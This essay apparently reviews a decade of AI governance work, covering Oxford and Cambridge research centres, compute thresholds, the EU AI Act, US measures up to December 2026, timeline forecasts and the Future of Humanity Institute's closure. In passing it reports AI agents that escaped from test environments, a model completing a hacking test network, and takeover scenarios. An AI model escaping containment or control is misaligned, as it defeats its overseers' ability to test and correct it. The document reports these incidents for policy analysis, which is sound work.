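Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The misconfigured router in the AI Security Institute's network made the test faulty, and under this rule both OpenAI models would have failed it. They might have failed without the fault too, but OpenAI could fairly have asked for a retest, so the rule needs a deadline for retesting.

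Any test will let some dangerous models through or stop some harmless ones. Suppose that 20 out of 100 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of those but also stops 10% of the harmless ones. It would stop 16 dangerous models, let four through, and delay eight harmless ones. Without a rule requiring the test, all 20 dangerous models would be released. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how long the eight harmless models are delayed and how much damage the four dangerous ones can do.

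Lawmakers should probably leave the details of the test out of the law. If Congress had passed such a rule in 2023 and specified the test, companies might now be passing one that no longer measured anything important. A law could instead require companies to take a test, create the power to block a release, and let a technical agency keep the test up to date. Lawmakers would then depend heavily on the agency's competence, which fits the view of Ojanen and colleagues' panel that enforcement matters more than technical detail.

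### Review and expiry

Someone also has to remove rules that no longer work. Ojanen and colleagues mention sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) suggests that public bodies review their AI controls every three or six months, looking at incidents, near misses and changes in what the models can do. Xavier has not tested this framework.

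Officials can easily skip a review if nothing happens when they do. An expiry date is harder to ignore, but it favours whoever wants the law to end, because they only have to delay the vote to renew it. AI companies have money for lobbying and legislatures are slow, so a good safeguard might expire just as models become dangerous enough to need it.

A legislature that writes a rule before the evidence is in can put different parts of it on different schedules. It could make the computing threshold expire every two years, with the agency's latest figure taking over if the legislature doesn't vote. The duty to test could stay in force until the legislature repeals it. Bommasani and colleagues want officials to be able to replace a threshold's whole method of measurement as well as change the number.

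## What did the centres produce, and was it ready in time?

In 2015 the Oxford-Cambridge centre promised to write policies that governments and companies would enact. About a year after winning the grant, it reported three papers, two workshops and eight unfinished projects to its funder. None of the papers contained a rule that a government could have passed.

Kumar dates all the papers to April 2016. Bostrom wrote about whether AI developers should publish their work, and Ord drafted the report on the atomic bomb that came out in its final form in 2022. Kumar reports press coverage only for the technical paper, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which led to hundreds of news articles. One workshop covered topics including geopolitics and "an enormous array of technical AI control topics". The other dealt with international governance, surveillance and how to classify risks.

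The unfinished projects were just as mixed:

- a paper by Bostrom and Dafoe on what people should want from advanced AI and how to get there
- a paper on "warning shots", meaning accidents that alarm people without destroying them
- a paper by Ord on AI arms races, which suggested that fully rational players might have strong reasons to avoid one (a more cheerful result than that of the 2013 race model)
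- technical work on decision theory with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute
- a study of technology forecasting, with particular attention to blockchains
- a research agenda on information hazards, which are truths that do harm when they spread
- a research group on the global politics of AI
- the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

One paper, one project and much of one workshop were technical, which is roughly a fifth of the list. The research group and the Leverhulme Centre probably mattered most. Dafoe was setting up the group with a colleague, Carrick Flynn, and it seems to have been the beginning of GovAI.

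By 2018 the researchers still had no policies ready to recommend. Jade Leung admitted in an interview that the team lacked "sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations". The page is dated September 2016, but the interview must be later because it mentions a report from March 2018. Dafoe said that researchers were still working out which problems were important and tractable. That fitted Ord's advice for the early years, but the centre had promised its funder that it would "formulate, analyze, and test" regulation, and it had not yet done so.

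### Should AI developers publish their work?

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the centre's main policy paper, is about how openly AI should be developed. Bostrom (2016) first issued it as a technical report, and the journal *Global Policy* published it the following year. Bostrom used "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code and promptly publishing algorithms and ideas. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were all doing a lot of this at the time, and the new company OpenAI was named after the idea.

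Bostrom thought openness was mostly good in the short term. Copying software costs almost nothing, so more people benefit if it is free. The long-term effect is less clear, because a company that has to give its ideas away may spend less on finding new ones.

His main worry was the last stage of a race to build superintelligence. If everybody has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the competitors, so more of them will be close to the front. If a developer needs six months to make a finished system safe, a two-year lead gives it enough time, but with a two-month lead it would have to let somebody less careful go first. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

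The number of rivals matters too, because one reckless team is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that each rival has an independent 10% chance of going ahead without safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is 19% with two rivals and 65% with ten.

Bostrom took the case for openness seriously. Elon Musk, a founder of OpenAI, had argued that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, and Bostrom agreed that openness makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits for itself. Outsiders can also find faults that developers miss, since developers probably deceive themselves more easily about safety than about ability, because they get less objective feedback on it. And if competitors expect to share in the benefits whoever wins, they have less reason to rush.

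A developer might try to get the advantages of both approaches by publishing everything at first and becoming secretive near the end. Bostrom noted that if a developer can stop sharing whenever it likes, its early openness does not guarantee that it will share the most valuable system.

His conclusions depend on what the developer shares:

| What a developer shares | Bostrom's view | Main reason |
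|---|---|---|
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Good | Outsiders can check and improve them |
| Goals, plans and how the organisation governs itself | Generally good | Rivals who trust each other have less reason to cut corners |
| What its systems can do, and what it expects next | Mixed | Society can prepare, but rivals may speed up |
| Algorithms and source code | Good now, risky near superintelligence | They bring competitors closer together |

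This is sensible advice, and the distinction between sharing safety methods and sharing code is still useful. But Bostrom had no data, called the analysis preliminary, and did not say who should decide when the risky period has begun. The disclosure rules that governments now favour similarly cover safety practices and test results rather than source code, but this resemblance does not show that the paper influenced them. Sandberg credits the paper with setting out key issues in a debate that became heated after ChatGPT, but does not name anyone in government who used it. Chatham House, a London think tank, later cited it as a sign of how strong the open approach still seemed in 2017.

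### From questions to estimates

Dafoe's governance programme, which began in 2017, produced much more on policy. According to Sandberg, Jeffrey Ding's 2018 report on China's AI capabilities corrected several common misconceptions about Chinese-American competition. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause" to spread the gains from advanced AI widely instead of leaving them with private owners. Sandberg calls the proposal influential but does not mention any company that adopted it.

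By 2025 the work had become much more specific. GovAI describes a report in which its researcher Luca Righetti estimated how test results for an AI model translate into a risk of bioterrorism. Righetti imagined a model that gave another 10% of science graduates the ability to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. Righetti estimated that this would raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0% and add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 ÷ 0.0085).

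Six subject experts and five highly rated forecasters reviewed the report and reached similar middle estimates, though all of them were very uncertain. The report is still a big improvement on saying that AI "could" be dangerous, because an official can change an input they disagree with and see how the answer changes.

Another GovAI study surveyed experts and forecasters on how growing AI abilities would affect the risk of an epidemic. It found that models had already passed thresholds the experts had not expected them to reach until after 2030. This directly supports the 2015 applicants' fear that a capability could arrive before anyone was ready, although it concerns one field and one group of experts.

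### How to judge influence

A policy's resemblance to an earlier paper is, on its own, weak evidence that the paper caused it, because the researchers and the officials may both have got the idea from someone else. Citations and researchers' moves into government are better evidence. If officials cite a paper, somebody in government has at least heard of it, although officials also cite papers to justify what they had already decided. A researcher who takes a government job probably brings ideas along, but outsiders can rarely tell which ones made a difference.

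British ministers cited the Oxford institute's work. A prime minister quoted Ord's book on existential risk at the United Nations, and the Paymaster General praised a 2021 report on resilience that institute staff had co-written. Eight of the institute's researchers also presented to parliament. This shows that people in power were listening, but both citations were of work on extreme risks in general. The evidence is different for three ideas that ended up in AI policy.

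### Computing thresholds

The thresholds that governments set for training compute are only an indirect measure of a model's danger. But a developer can tell before training begins whether a model will cross one, and the paperwork is affordable for any company that can buy that much compute.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) discussed such a threshold in an appendix. It gave 10²⁶ operations as an example, which it estimated would cost around $100 million in computing alone, but made no definite recommendation.

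Less than four months later, President Biden signed an executive order that made developers notify the government about models above 10²⁶ operations. The match is striking, but 10²⁶ is a round number that others could easily have chosen. The order also had details of its own, such as a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences (*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The resemblance and the timing suggest a link, but there is no citation or known go-between to confirm it.

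The European Union set the threshold in its AI Act ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) found that both governments were mostly using thresholds as they would have advised. Their paper came out after the American order and after European negotiators had agreed their text, so it cannot have caused either. They also thought that most AI rules should not depend on the amount of computing used in training.

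Legal scholars use this research. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), which calls thresholds simple but imprecise, cites Heim and Koessler and a paper that LawAI's director co-wrote. The centres' influence on the academic debate is much easier to show than their influence on the laws.

Governments also left out one of the more useful suggestions, a formula from Anderljung and colleagues that would lower the threshold automatically as training methods improve, much as some laws adjust sums of money for inflation. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the AI Act lets officials update the threshold but contains no such formula. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025, before its threshold needed adjusting.

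### Standards, reporting and oversight

Most of *Frontier AI Regulation* is about what governments should do with the models a threshold picks out. It gives three reasons these models are hard to regulate: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and models spread quickly. In early 2023, for instance, Meta gave selected researchers access to its language model LLaMA, and within about a week users had posted it on several websites.

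Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to do three things:

1. Set up a process in which experts write safety standards and keep revising them.
2. Get information from developers through registration, reporting, audits and protection for whistleblowers.
3. Make developers comply, for example by giving a regulator the power to issue fines or requiring a licence to release a model.

They also proposed some initial standards. Developers would test for dangerous abilities, let outside experts examine the model, and use the results to decide whether to release it. After release, they would run a lighter assessment about every three months, since users often find new ways to get more out of a model.

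Leung, who had no concrete recommendations in 2018, helped make detailed ones five years later as one of the six lead authors. Leung had moved to OpenAI by then. The other authors included people from GovAI, CSER, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and they admitted that relying on industry expertise could bias the rules towards industry.

European law now contains much of this. Developers of models above the EU threshold must notify the European Commission, test their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. But the paper cites a draft of the AI Act that already included a European AI Office, so the influence probably ran in both directions. Judging from the paper alone, the only evidence that it influenced the law is again the resemblance between them.

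By November 2025 Leung was the British prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, which does the kind of outside testing that the paper recommended. This is good evidence that someone carried the ideas into government, but it does not show that the ideas led to the testing. The government may have hired Leung because it already wanted to test models.

### The European code of practice

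The best evidence of the centres' influence comes from the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which details how companies can meet the broad duties that the AI Act sets for developers. GovAI reports that Markus Anderljung, first author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, helped draft the code as a vice-chair. LawAI reports that its director, Christoph Winter, gave the European AI Office legal advice on the safety and security chapter. The code came out in July 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it.

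These were formal roles in writing an official document, which are much stronger evidence than a similarity between texts. LawAI also trained people who now work for the regulator. Two of its former research scholars joined the AI Office in 2025, and by the end of that year two more and a former summer fellow had jobs there starting in 2026.

All of this comes from the two organisations' own annual reports, which do not show which passages Anderljung or Winter changed, or what the code would have looked like without them. The AI Act provided for a code in any case. At most, the evidence supports the claim that people from these centres helped decide how the law would work after European politicians had decided to have it.

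The evidence from the United States is thinner. LawAI sent comments on a draft of the California report on frontier AI in April 2025 and was "satisfied" with the final version in June, but it does not say which of its suggestions the report adopted. It also briefed congressional staff on a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate, which had plenty of other advice, rejected the proposal that summer.

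### What is binding in December 2026

When Bostrom applied for the grant, no government had rules for advanced AI. Several now do, though not all of them bind developers.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| EU code of practice | In use since 2025 | No, but it helps companies comply with the Act |
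| US state transparency laws | Some in force | Yes |
| US order on access before release | In effect since June 2026 | No |
| US export controls | Government used them to withdraw two models in June 2026 | Yes |
| White House Accord | First deadline is 31 December 2026 | No |

The EU's powers are the most complete. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had escaped from test environments. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the EU's powers do not apply to some of the most worrying incidents so far.

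California and New York have also passed laws with new requirements for AI companies, mostly about transparency. GovAI's risk management team expected to spend much of 2026 studying how companies could meet these and the European requirements.

The federal government has relied mainly on voluntary agreements. The June 2026 order set up a "voluntary framework" in which officials could see the strongest models up to 30 days before release, which is plenty of time for a test like the AI Security Institute's four-day one. But the government can also apply pressure. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to an October account in Lawfare, an American legal publication. Lawfare called this a "de facto" licensing system, even though the order says that it does not create one. *Frontier AI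 Regulation* had also proposed licensing, but with published standards and a regulator. The American government got a similar power through trade law, which leaves companies much less sure of what they must do to pass than they would be under that proposal.

On 29 September President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed it, promising internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The next day Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

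Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies and the president's AI task force agreed deadlines for four of the accord's goals, though the accord itself is still "nonbinding". The companies must hire outside auditors by the end of December. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The auditors may therefore start work before anyone has agreed what they should audit against. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the government was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

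GovAI had published a framework in 2025 for outsiders to check whether AI companies keep their safety promises, which is close to what the accord's auditors will do. There is no sign that anyone in the White House used it.

### Did it take decades?

The 2015 applicants said that safety strategies "may require decades to implement". They were too pessimistic about ordinary legislation. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and got its powers over general-purpose models in August 2026, a little over five years later and 11 years after the 2015 grant.

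The centres' early work probably made the policy response a little faster. The AI Act would have existed without them, but the AI Office had to recruit people who already understood advanced AI, and in 2025 some of them came from programmes that had been running for years. If nobody had started until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, there would have been fewer such people to hire. It is hard to say more, because we can't observe the same decade without the centres.

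A law is also only one part of a safety strategy, and the applicants' estimate of "decades" may still be right for the parts that depend on a scientific discovery or on rival governments. After 11 years, nobody has a reliable way to ensure that a system does what its makers intend if it is smarter than they are, and no treaty limits the development of advanced AI. If such a treaty took as long to come into force after 2015 as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did after the bombing of Hiroshima, it would take effect in early 2040.

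### How much time is left?

Whether 2040 would be soon enough depends on forecasts that differ by more than a decade. The AI Futures Project is an American forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group considers this milestone reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A later update moved the forecasts slightly earlier.

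In November 2026 the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* sharply shortened the group's timelines. Everyone who contributed to it now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, and gave different figures in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month.

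| Forecast from November 2026 | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Ege Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% chance before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

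The forecasts differ partly because they concern different milestones. Full automation presumably includes physical work, so it could come years after AI has surpassed researchers at desk work. But the forecasters also disagree about comparable events. The AI Futures Project gives one such event at least a 35% chance of happening before 2028, while Erdil gives it about a 20% chance before 2029.

A cautious planner who accepts either forecast should want the most important safeguards within about two years, because even Erdil's figures give the danger more than a one-in-ten chance of arriving before 2029. Erdil's forecast, however, leaves a good chance that slower work will also finish in time. If governments began setting up an international inspection agency now and took as long as they did with the IAEA after Hiroshima, it would open in late 2038. That is shortly before Erdil's median and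 more than ten years after the AI Futures Project's date.

### Which safeguards exist

| Part of a safety strategy | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Exist, but cannot show that an ability is absent |
| Duty to report serious incidents | Exists in the EU for the largest models |
| Power to take a model off the market | Exists in the EU; the US has used export controls |
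| Outside audits at the main American companies | Promised, with standards still to come |
| Independent check on how much computing a developer used | Does not exist |
| Reliable control of systems smarter than people | Does not exist |
| Binding agreement between the United States and China on advanced AI | Does not exist |

Most existing safeguards are ones that a government or company can set up alone. The missing ones need either a technical breakthrough or a rival's consent. The same was true of atomic energy in the 1940s.

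The missing check on computing weakens some existing safeguards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that neither the EU nor the Biden administration set up an independent technical way to verify the figures developers report or to detect training runs they leave out. A developer could also stay below a threshold by training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, or by splitting the work between places with different reporting rules. A treaty limiting training computing would have the same problem, and a government would have much more reason to cheat than a company that wants to sell products in Europe.

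For AI hacking, the timing was close. An AI model first completed the AI Security Institute's small test network in April 2026. The European Commission got its enforcement powers in August, a few months before OpenAI released a more dangerous model, GPT-6.2 Astra, rated "Critical", in November. The American companies' outside auditors are due at the end of December, about a month after that release. Neither the Commission nor the auditors would have been much use if nobody had been able to control the model, because regulators can order a company to withdraw a product but cannot tell its engineers how to make it safe.

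The regulators are also short of money. LawAI puts the annual budget of the American government's centre for AI standards at about $10 million, and compares this with the €190 million that Meta reportedly offered one AI researcher. The European AI Office and the British AI Security Institute each had less than €190 million to spend in a year. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues suggested that governments pay for better tests and for academics' computing time, neither of which would have required predicting what the next model could do.

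## Can universities house this work, and is it independent?

Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute, its half of the 2015 partnership, on 16 April 2024. At its peak the institute had about 40 staff, and it once won the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy.

The two fullest accounts of what happened are sympathetic to the institute. Sandberg worked there from 2006 until the end, and describes his report as an epitaph that "will not be unbiased". Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, drew on interviews with Bostrom and many former staff, but got only a short statement from the university. A shorter version, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, ran in a magazine that discloses funding from Open Philanthropy, which was also the institute's main donor. Outsiders therefore know much less about Oxford's side.

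### From three researchers to forty

In 2005 James Martin, a technology entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million, and a small part of it paid for Bostrom's institute. For the first few years Bostrom had only three salaried researchers, and they sometimes had to work on less relevant topics to pay the bills.

Money became plentiful after Bostrom's 2014 bestseller, *Superintelligence*. Open Philanthropy gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Researchers could set up their own teams, and the institute reached its peak just before the pandemic.

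The institute never spent a large part of the £13.3 million. Sandberg says that the faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring, and in 2020 the faculty froze hiring and fundraising. Ough adds that the hiring freeze occasionally eased after negotiation. By June 2022 the institute was back to its 2017 size, and in late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts.

Dafoe's governance programme had grown into the institute's largest team by 2021, when it left the university to escape what Sandberg calls "bureaucratic restrictions". The team is now GovAI, an independent non-profit. During 2025 it grew from about 30 to 40 full-time staff, and its spending nearly doubled to $11.9 million. It also moved its British office from Oxford to London. The institute could not have expanded like this under its hiring freeze. GovAI describes 2025 as its "first full year as an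 independent organization", so another body presumably handled some of its affairs for a time after it left the university.

### Why did Oxford close the institute?

Oxford's statement gave very little explanation for closing the institute. The university said that it regularly considers the best structures for research and had decided on the closure after doing so. It also recognised the institute's "important contribution". Bostrom told Ough that the reason Oxford gave him was a lack of "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute, and Oxford has not contradicted this.

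The closing notice on the Future of Humanity Institute's website attributes the closure to "administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Staff had a joke unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into their account after everyone had approved it. At five minutes an email, that is a little over three working days, which would annoy anybody but would hardly be enough to close an institute.

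Delays did more harm, because researchers who study fast-moving dangers need money quickly. During the first wave of Covid-19, Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project at the institute and was offered philanthropic money to extend it worldwide. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the extension never happened.

The faculty had grievances too, most of them small. The institute's staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept paying. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at the institute before helping to set up CSER in Cambridge, later wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

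Some insiders blamed Bostrom's management. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led the scheme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that the institute neglected university politics, misjudged how its messages would sound, and kept an informal structure that no longer suited its size. The institute once asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy, and staff say Oxford reacted badly.

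Niel Bowerman, once the institute's assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued "peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals", while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". The institute had also become bigger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its staff were not philosophers. The faculty had to answer for their contracts, travel and conduct but did not share their sense of urgency, so it had good reason to want the institute to have fewer staff.

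The freeze began in 2020, so it cannot have been a response to the two scandals that hit the institute later. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, which had been expected to fund much work on humanity's long-term future, collapsed in 2022, and an old email of Bostrom's became public in January 2023. Either could have influenced the later decision about contracts, although Bostrom says the university told him that the email had not. Oxford does not seem to have objected to the subject. Within four months it had announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, for "big-picture thinking" about AI, with entirely new staff.

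Ord called the institute's closure "overdetermined", which is probably right. In 2019 its staff listed threats to the institute in a shared document, and many of them suggested some kind of trouble with the administration. They saw the risk years ahead and still did not prevent it, and research centres have the same problem with larger risks.

### What the critics said

Bostrom sent the email to an online discussion group in 1996, when he was 23. He wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people, and he quoted a racial slur. He says he apologised within a day. When he learned in 2023 that the email was about to come out, he published it himself with a new apology, which repudiated the email and called it "disgusting". He also wrote that whether genes contribute to differences between groups was outside his expertise. Some of the institute's staff disliked the apology as well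 as the email. Oxford suspended Bostrom and investigated. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought the apology sincere.

Émile Torres found the email and used it in a broader attack on longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Torres and other critics argued that eugenics lay behind the movement. The Guardian called Bostrom an "Elon Musk-backed philosopher" in its headline on the closure and also published an article on the institute's "contested legacy". Such controversy affects who applies for jobs at a centre and which ministers will meet its staff, though not whether a model of an AI race is sound. The damage was greater because the institute depended so much on one man's reputation.

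Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at the institute, told Ough that a good part of its work was of low quality and perhaps even harmful. She thinks researchers should study the institutions and incentives that keep producing dangers such as AI, pandemics and climate change, rather than treat these as separate risks. Factory farming, for example, makes some pandemics more likely because a few firms take the profits while everyone shares the risk, and better masks would not change that.

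The institute usually replied that a small group is unlikely to get quick results by working on causes that deep. It could also have pointed out that some of its own people worked on them. Dafoe's idea of structural risk, for example, is about such incentives.

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, thinks AI has moved away from the Future of Humanity Institute's best-known scenario, in which a single system breaks out and takes over. But he credits its researchers with years of serious study behind their public claims. Ough raises the possibility that Bostrom's vivid writing helped convince company founders of how powerful AI could be. Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before OpenAI existed. If the book drew ambitious people into the race, the institute may have added to the danger it was studying. Nobody can measure this effect, and the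 book also brought many people into safety work.

### What does a university give in return?

The main benefit of being housed in a university is credibility. Parliament and the United Nations invited the institute's researchers to speak, and an Oxford address must have helped a group whose subject sounded like science fiction. Staff valued the Oxford name so much that they were reluctant to leave, even when the institute was clearly in trouble. They discussed joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics faculty or becoming independent, but did none of these. Bostrom later told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

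Most of the institute's researchers had contracts of two or three years, and only about 30% received an extension, so tenure, which is meant to protect academics who say unpopular things, did little for them. Sandberg defends the short contracts because they let the institute take chances on unusual people when the university made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone. But they also give researchers a strong reason not to annoy the director, especially in a field with few other employers. This fits Cremer's complaint that Bostrom's leadership overrode signs of trouble.

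Peer review is slow, and as the institute grew richer its staff felt less pressure to publish in journals, which let them work on topics that journals did not yet cover. But outsiders cannot check research that stays private. In the 2019 document, someone warned that too much research stayed in private files. Ten colleagues agreed, a relatively high number given that the most popular suggestion got only 15 votes.

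Universities also bring many disciplines together, at least in theory. The institute's scholarships attracted doctoral students in law, engineering, medicine and zoology, but the philosophy faculty found it nearly impossible to hire senior researchers from other disciplines. This was partly because Oxford had put the institute in that faculty. The Oxford Martin School, which works across faculties, now houses the AI Governance Initiative, so Oxford can evidently accommodate such work.

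The two Cambridge centres, CSER and the Leverhulme Centre, have outlived the institute, though not because they had more money. The Leverhulme Centre's founding grant of £10 million was smaller than Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant, but it was spread over ten years, and Sandberg concluded from Oxford's experience that long-term funding is more valuable than big funding. The Cambridge centres may also have been easier for other academics to accept, because they cover subjects that other departments already study, such as environmental risk and algorithmic transparency. Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's first executive director, had also seen at Oxford how a bad relationship with a university can harm a centre.

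These are plausible guesses from very few cases. The Global Priorities Institute, which also studied big questions about the future, supports the idea that fitting in matters. It was in the same philosophy faculty as Bostrom's institute but outlived that institute, and Ough describes it as "less zany" and "more academically legible". The Leverhulme Centre's original ten years of funding have only just ended, and how it does on other funding will be a better test of these guesses.

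### Who pays

The institute's dependence on particular donors changed over time. From 2005 to 2016, about 60% of its money came from the Oxford Martin School, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. Sandberg then lists these major grants:

| Funder | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| European Research Council | Not given | €2 million |
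| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

Open Philanthropy provided about 85% of this total at the exchange rates of the time. Its share of what the institute spent was lower, and would be about three quarters if half of the 2018 grant went unspent.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is also one of three institutional funders that GovAI thanks for their support in 2025, along with the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, pays for training at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. One family's money has therefore supported three of the main organisations in the field, as well as the magazine that published an account of the first one's closure.

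Donors can affect what a field believes by choosing whom to fund, without interfering with anyone's research. Suppose 100 researchers apply for funding, split evenly on whether advanced AI could cause extinction. If donors who worry about extinction fund 40 of the worried half and ten of the others, 80% of the funded experts will be worried. They may all be honest and competent, but a minister who consults them will think that experts agree far more than they do. This is a good reason to ask how a centre chooses its staff, and to look for advice outside the field.

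The centres can reply that all funding influences research. When Bostrom's institute lacked unrestricted funds, it had to apply for academic grants and, by its own account, do less relevant work to get them. Amlin's money came with an obligation to study risk in the insurance industry. Open Philanthropy's large grant had far fewer conditions, and the researchers felt freer as a result.

GovAI's recent research also seems to go beyond concern about extinction, and includes results that don't make AI look especially dangerous. In 2025 its researchers found that AI tools raised productivity by 34–140% on most of the legal tasks they tested, and that a data centre costs about as much to build and run in the United Arab Emirates as in the United States.

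Researchers who already agree with their funder can easily feel independent. A centre with one dominant donor is also fragile. Bankman-Fried's fall showed how quickly a source of money can disappear, and it embarrassed people who had only loose ties to that money. A centre with five funders who want different things has more paperwork, but no single funder can close it or change its conclusions.

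### Who moves where

People often move between the centres, the companies and governments. Jan Leike worked at Bostrom's institute, helped develop the method now used to train chatbots from human feedback, led alignment research at OpenAI and then went to Anthropic. Leung went from GovAI's early team to OpenAI and then to the British government. Some participants in GovAI's 2025 programmes now work at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft, and others work at the AI Security Institute. GovAI also lends staff to the British technology ministry and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

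People who move between AI companies, regulators and research centres spread knowledge that is otherwise hard to get. A regulator who has worked at an AI company knows which questions to ask, and a company with former governance researchers on its staff may write better safety rules. But a researcher who hopes to join Anthropic has a reason to criticise it less.

GovAI also advises AI companies directly on their safety frameworks. In the same year, its researchers raised concerns about companies that allow themselves to weaken safeguards when a competitor releases a similar model. Access to the companies has evidently not silenced them, but it could still affect their tone or choice of topics, which is much harder to see. Centres could reduce the problem with little effort by publishing a list of the companies they advise and by keeping researchers off any assessment of a company they have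 applied to join.

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio published an appeal titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". If safety-minded staff follow his advice, universities and governments could gain people who know how the strongest models are built. But the companies would lose the employees most likely to object to a dangerous release, and might replace them with people who care less about safety. Leaving is probably more useful for someone whom managers already ignore than for someone who can delay a release.

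There are also few positions in the field. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025 for about 80 three-month fellowships. An experienced engineer would have a better chance than most applicants, but would be paid on a university scale and, at some institutions, would face the sort of hiring rules that stopped Bostrom's institute from growing.

### A public centre in New York

On 10 November 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, launched a centre that avoids some of these problems. *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026), from the State University of New York (SUNY), describes the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, based at SUNY's Binghamton University. A June newsletter in Empire AI's *Press Releases* (2026) reports an earlier announcement of the plan.

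The centre will independently test the most advanced AI systems, conduct scientific research and train safety experts, according to *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026). Its researchers will examine whether people can manipulate AI systems and whether the systems can produce dangerous results or compromise privacy, according to *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (CBS News, 2026). The interim directors are computer scientists Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia.

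Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director of New York's AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that more than 80 researchers will take part while staying at their own universities. The centre can therefore start without hiring 80 people through one faculty. Those with tenure will also keep it whatever they find, which is better protection than most of Bostrom's staff had. However, the centre will have to compete with their existing jobs for their time.

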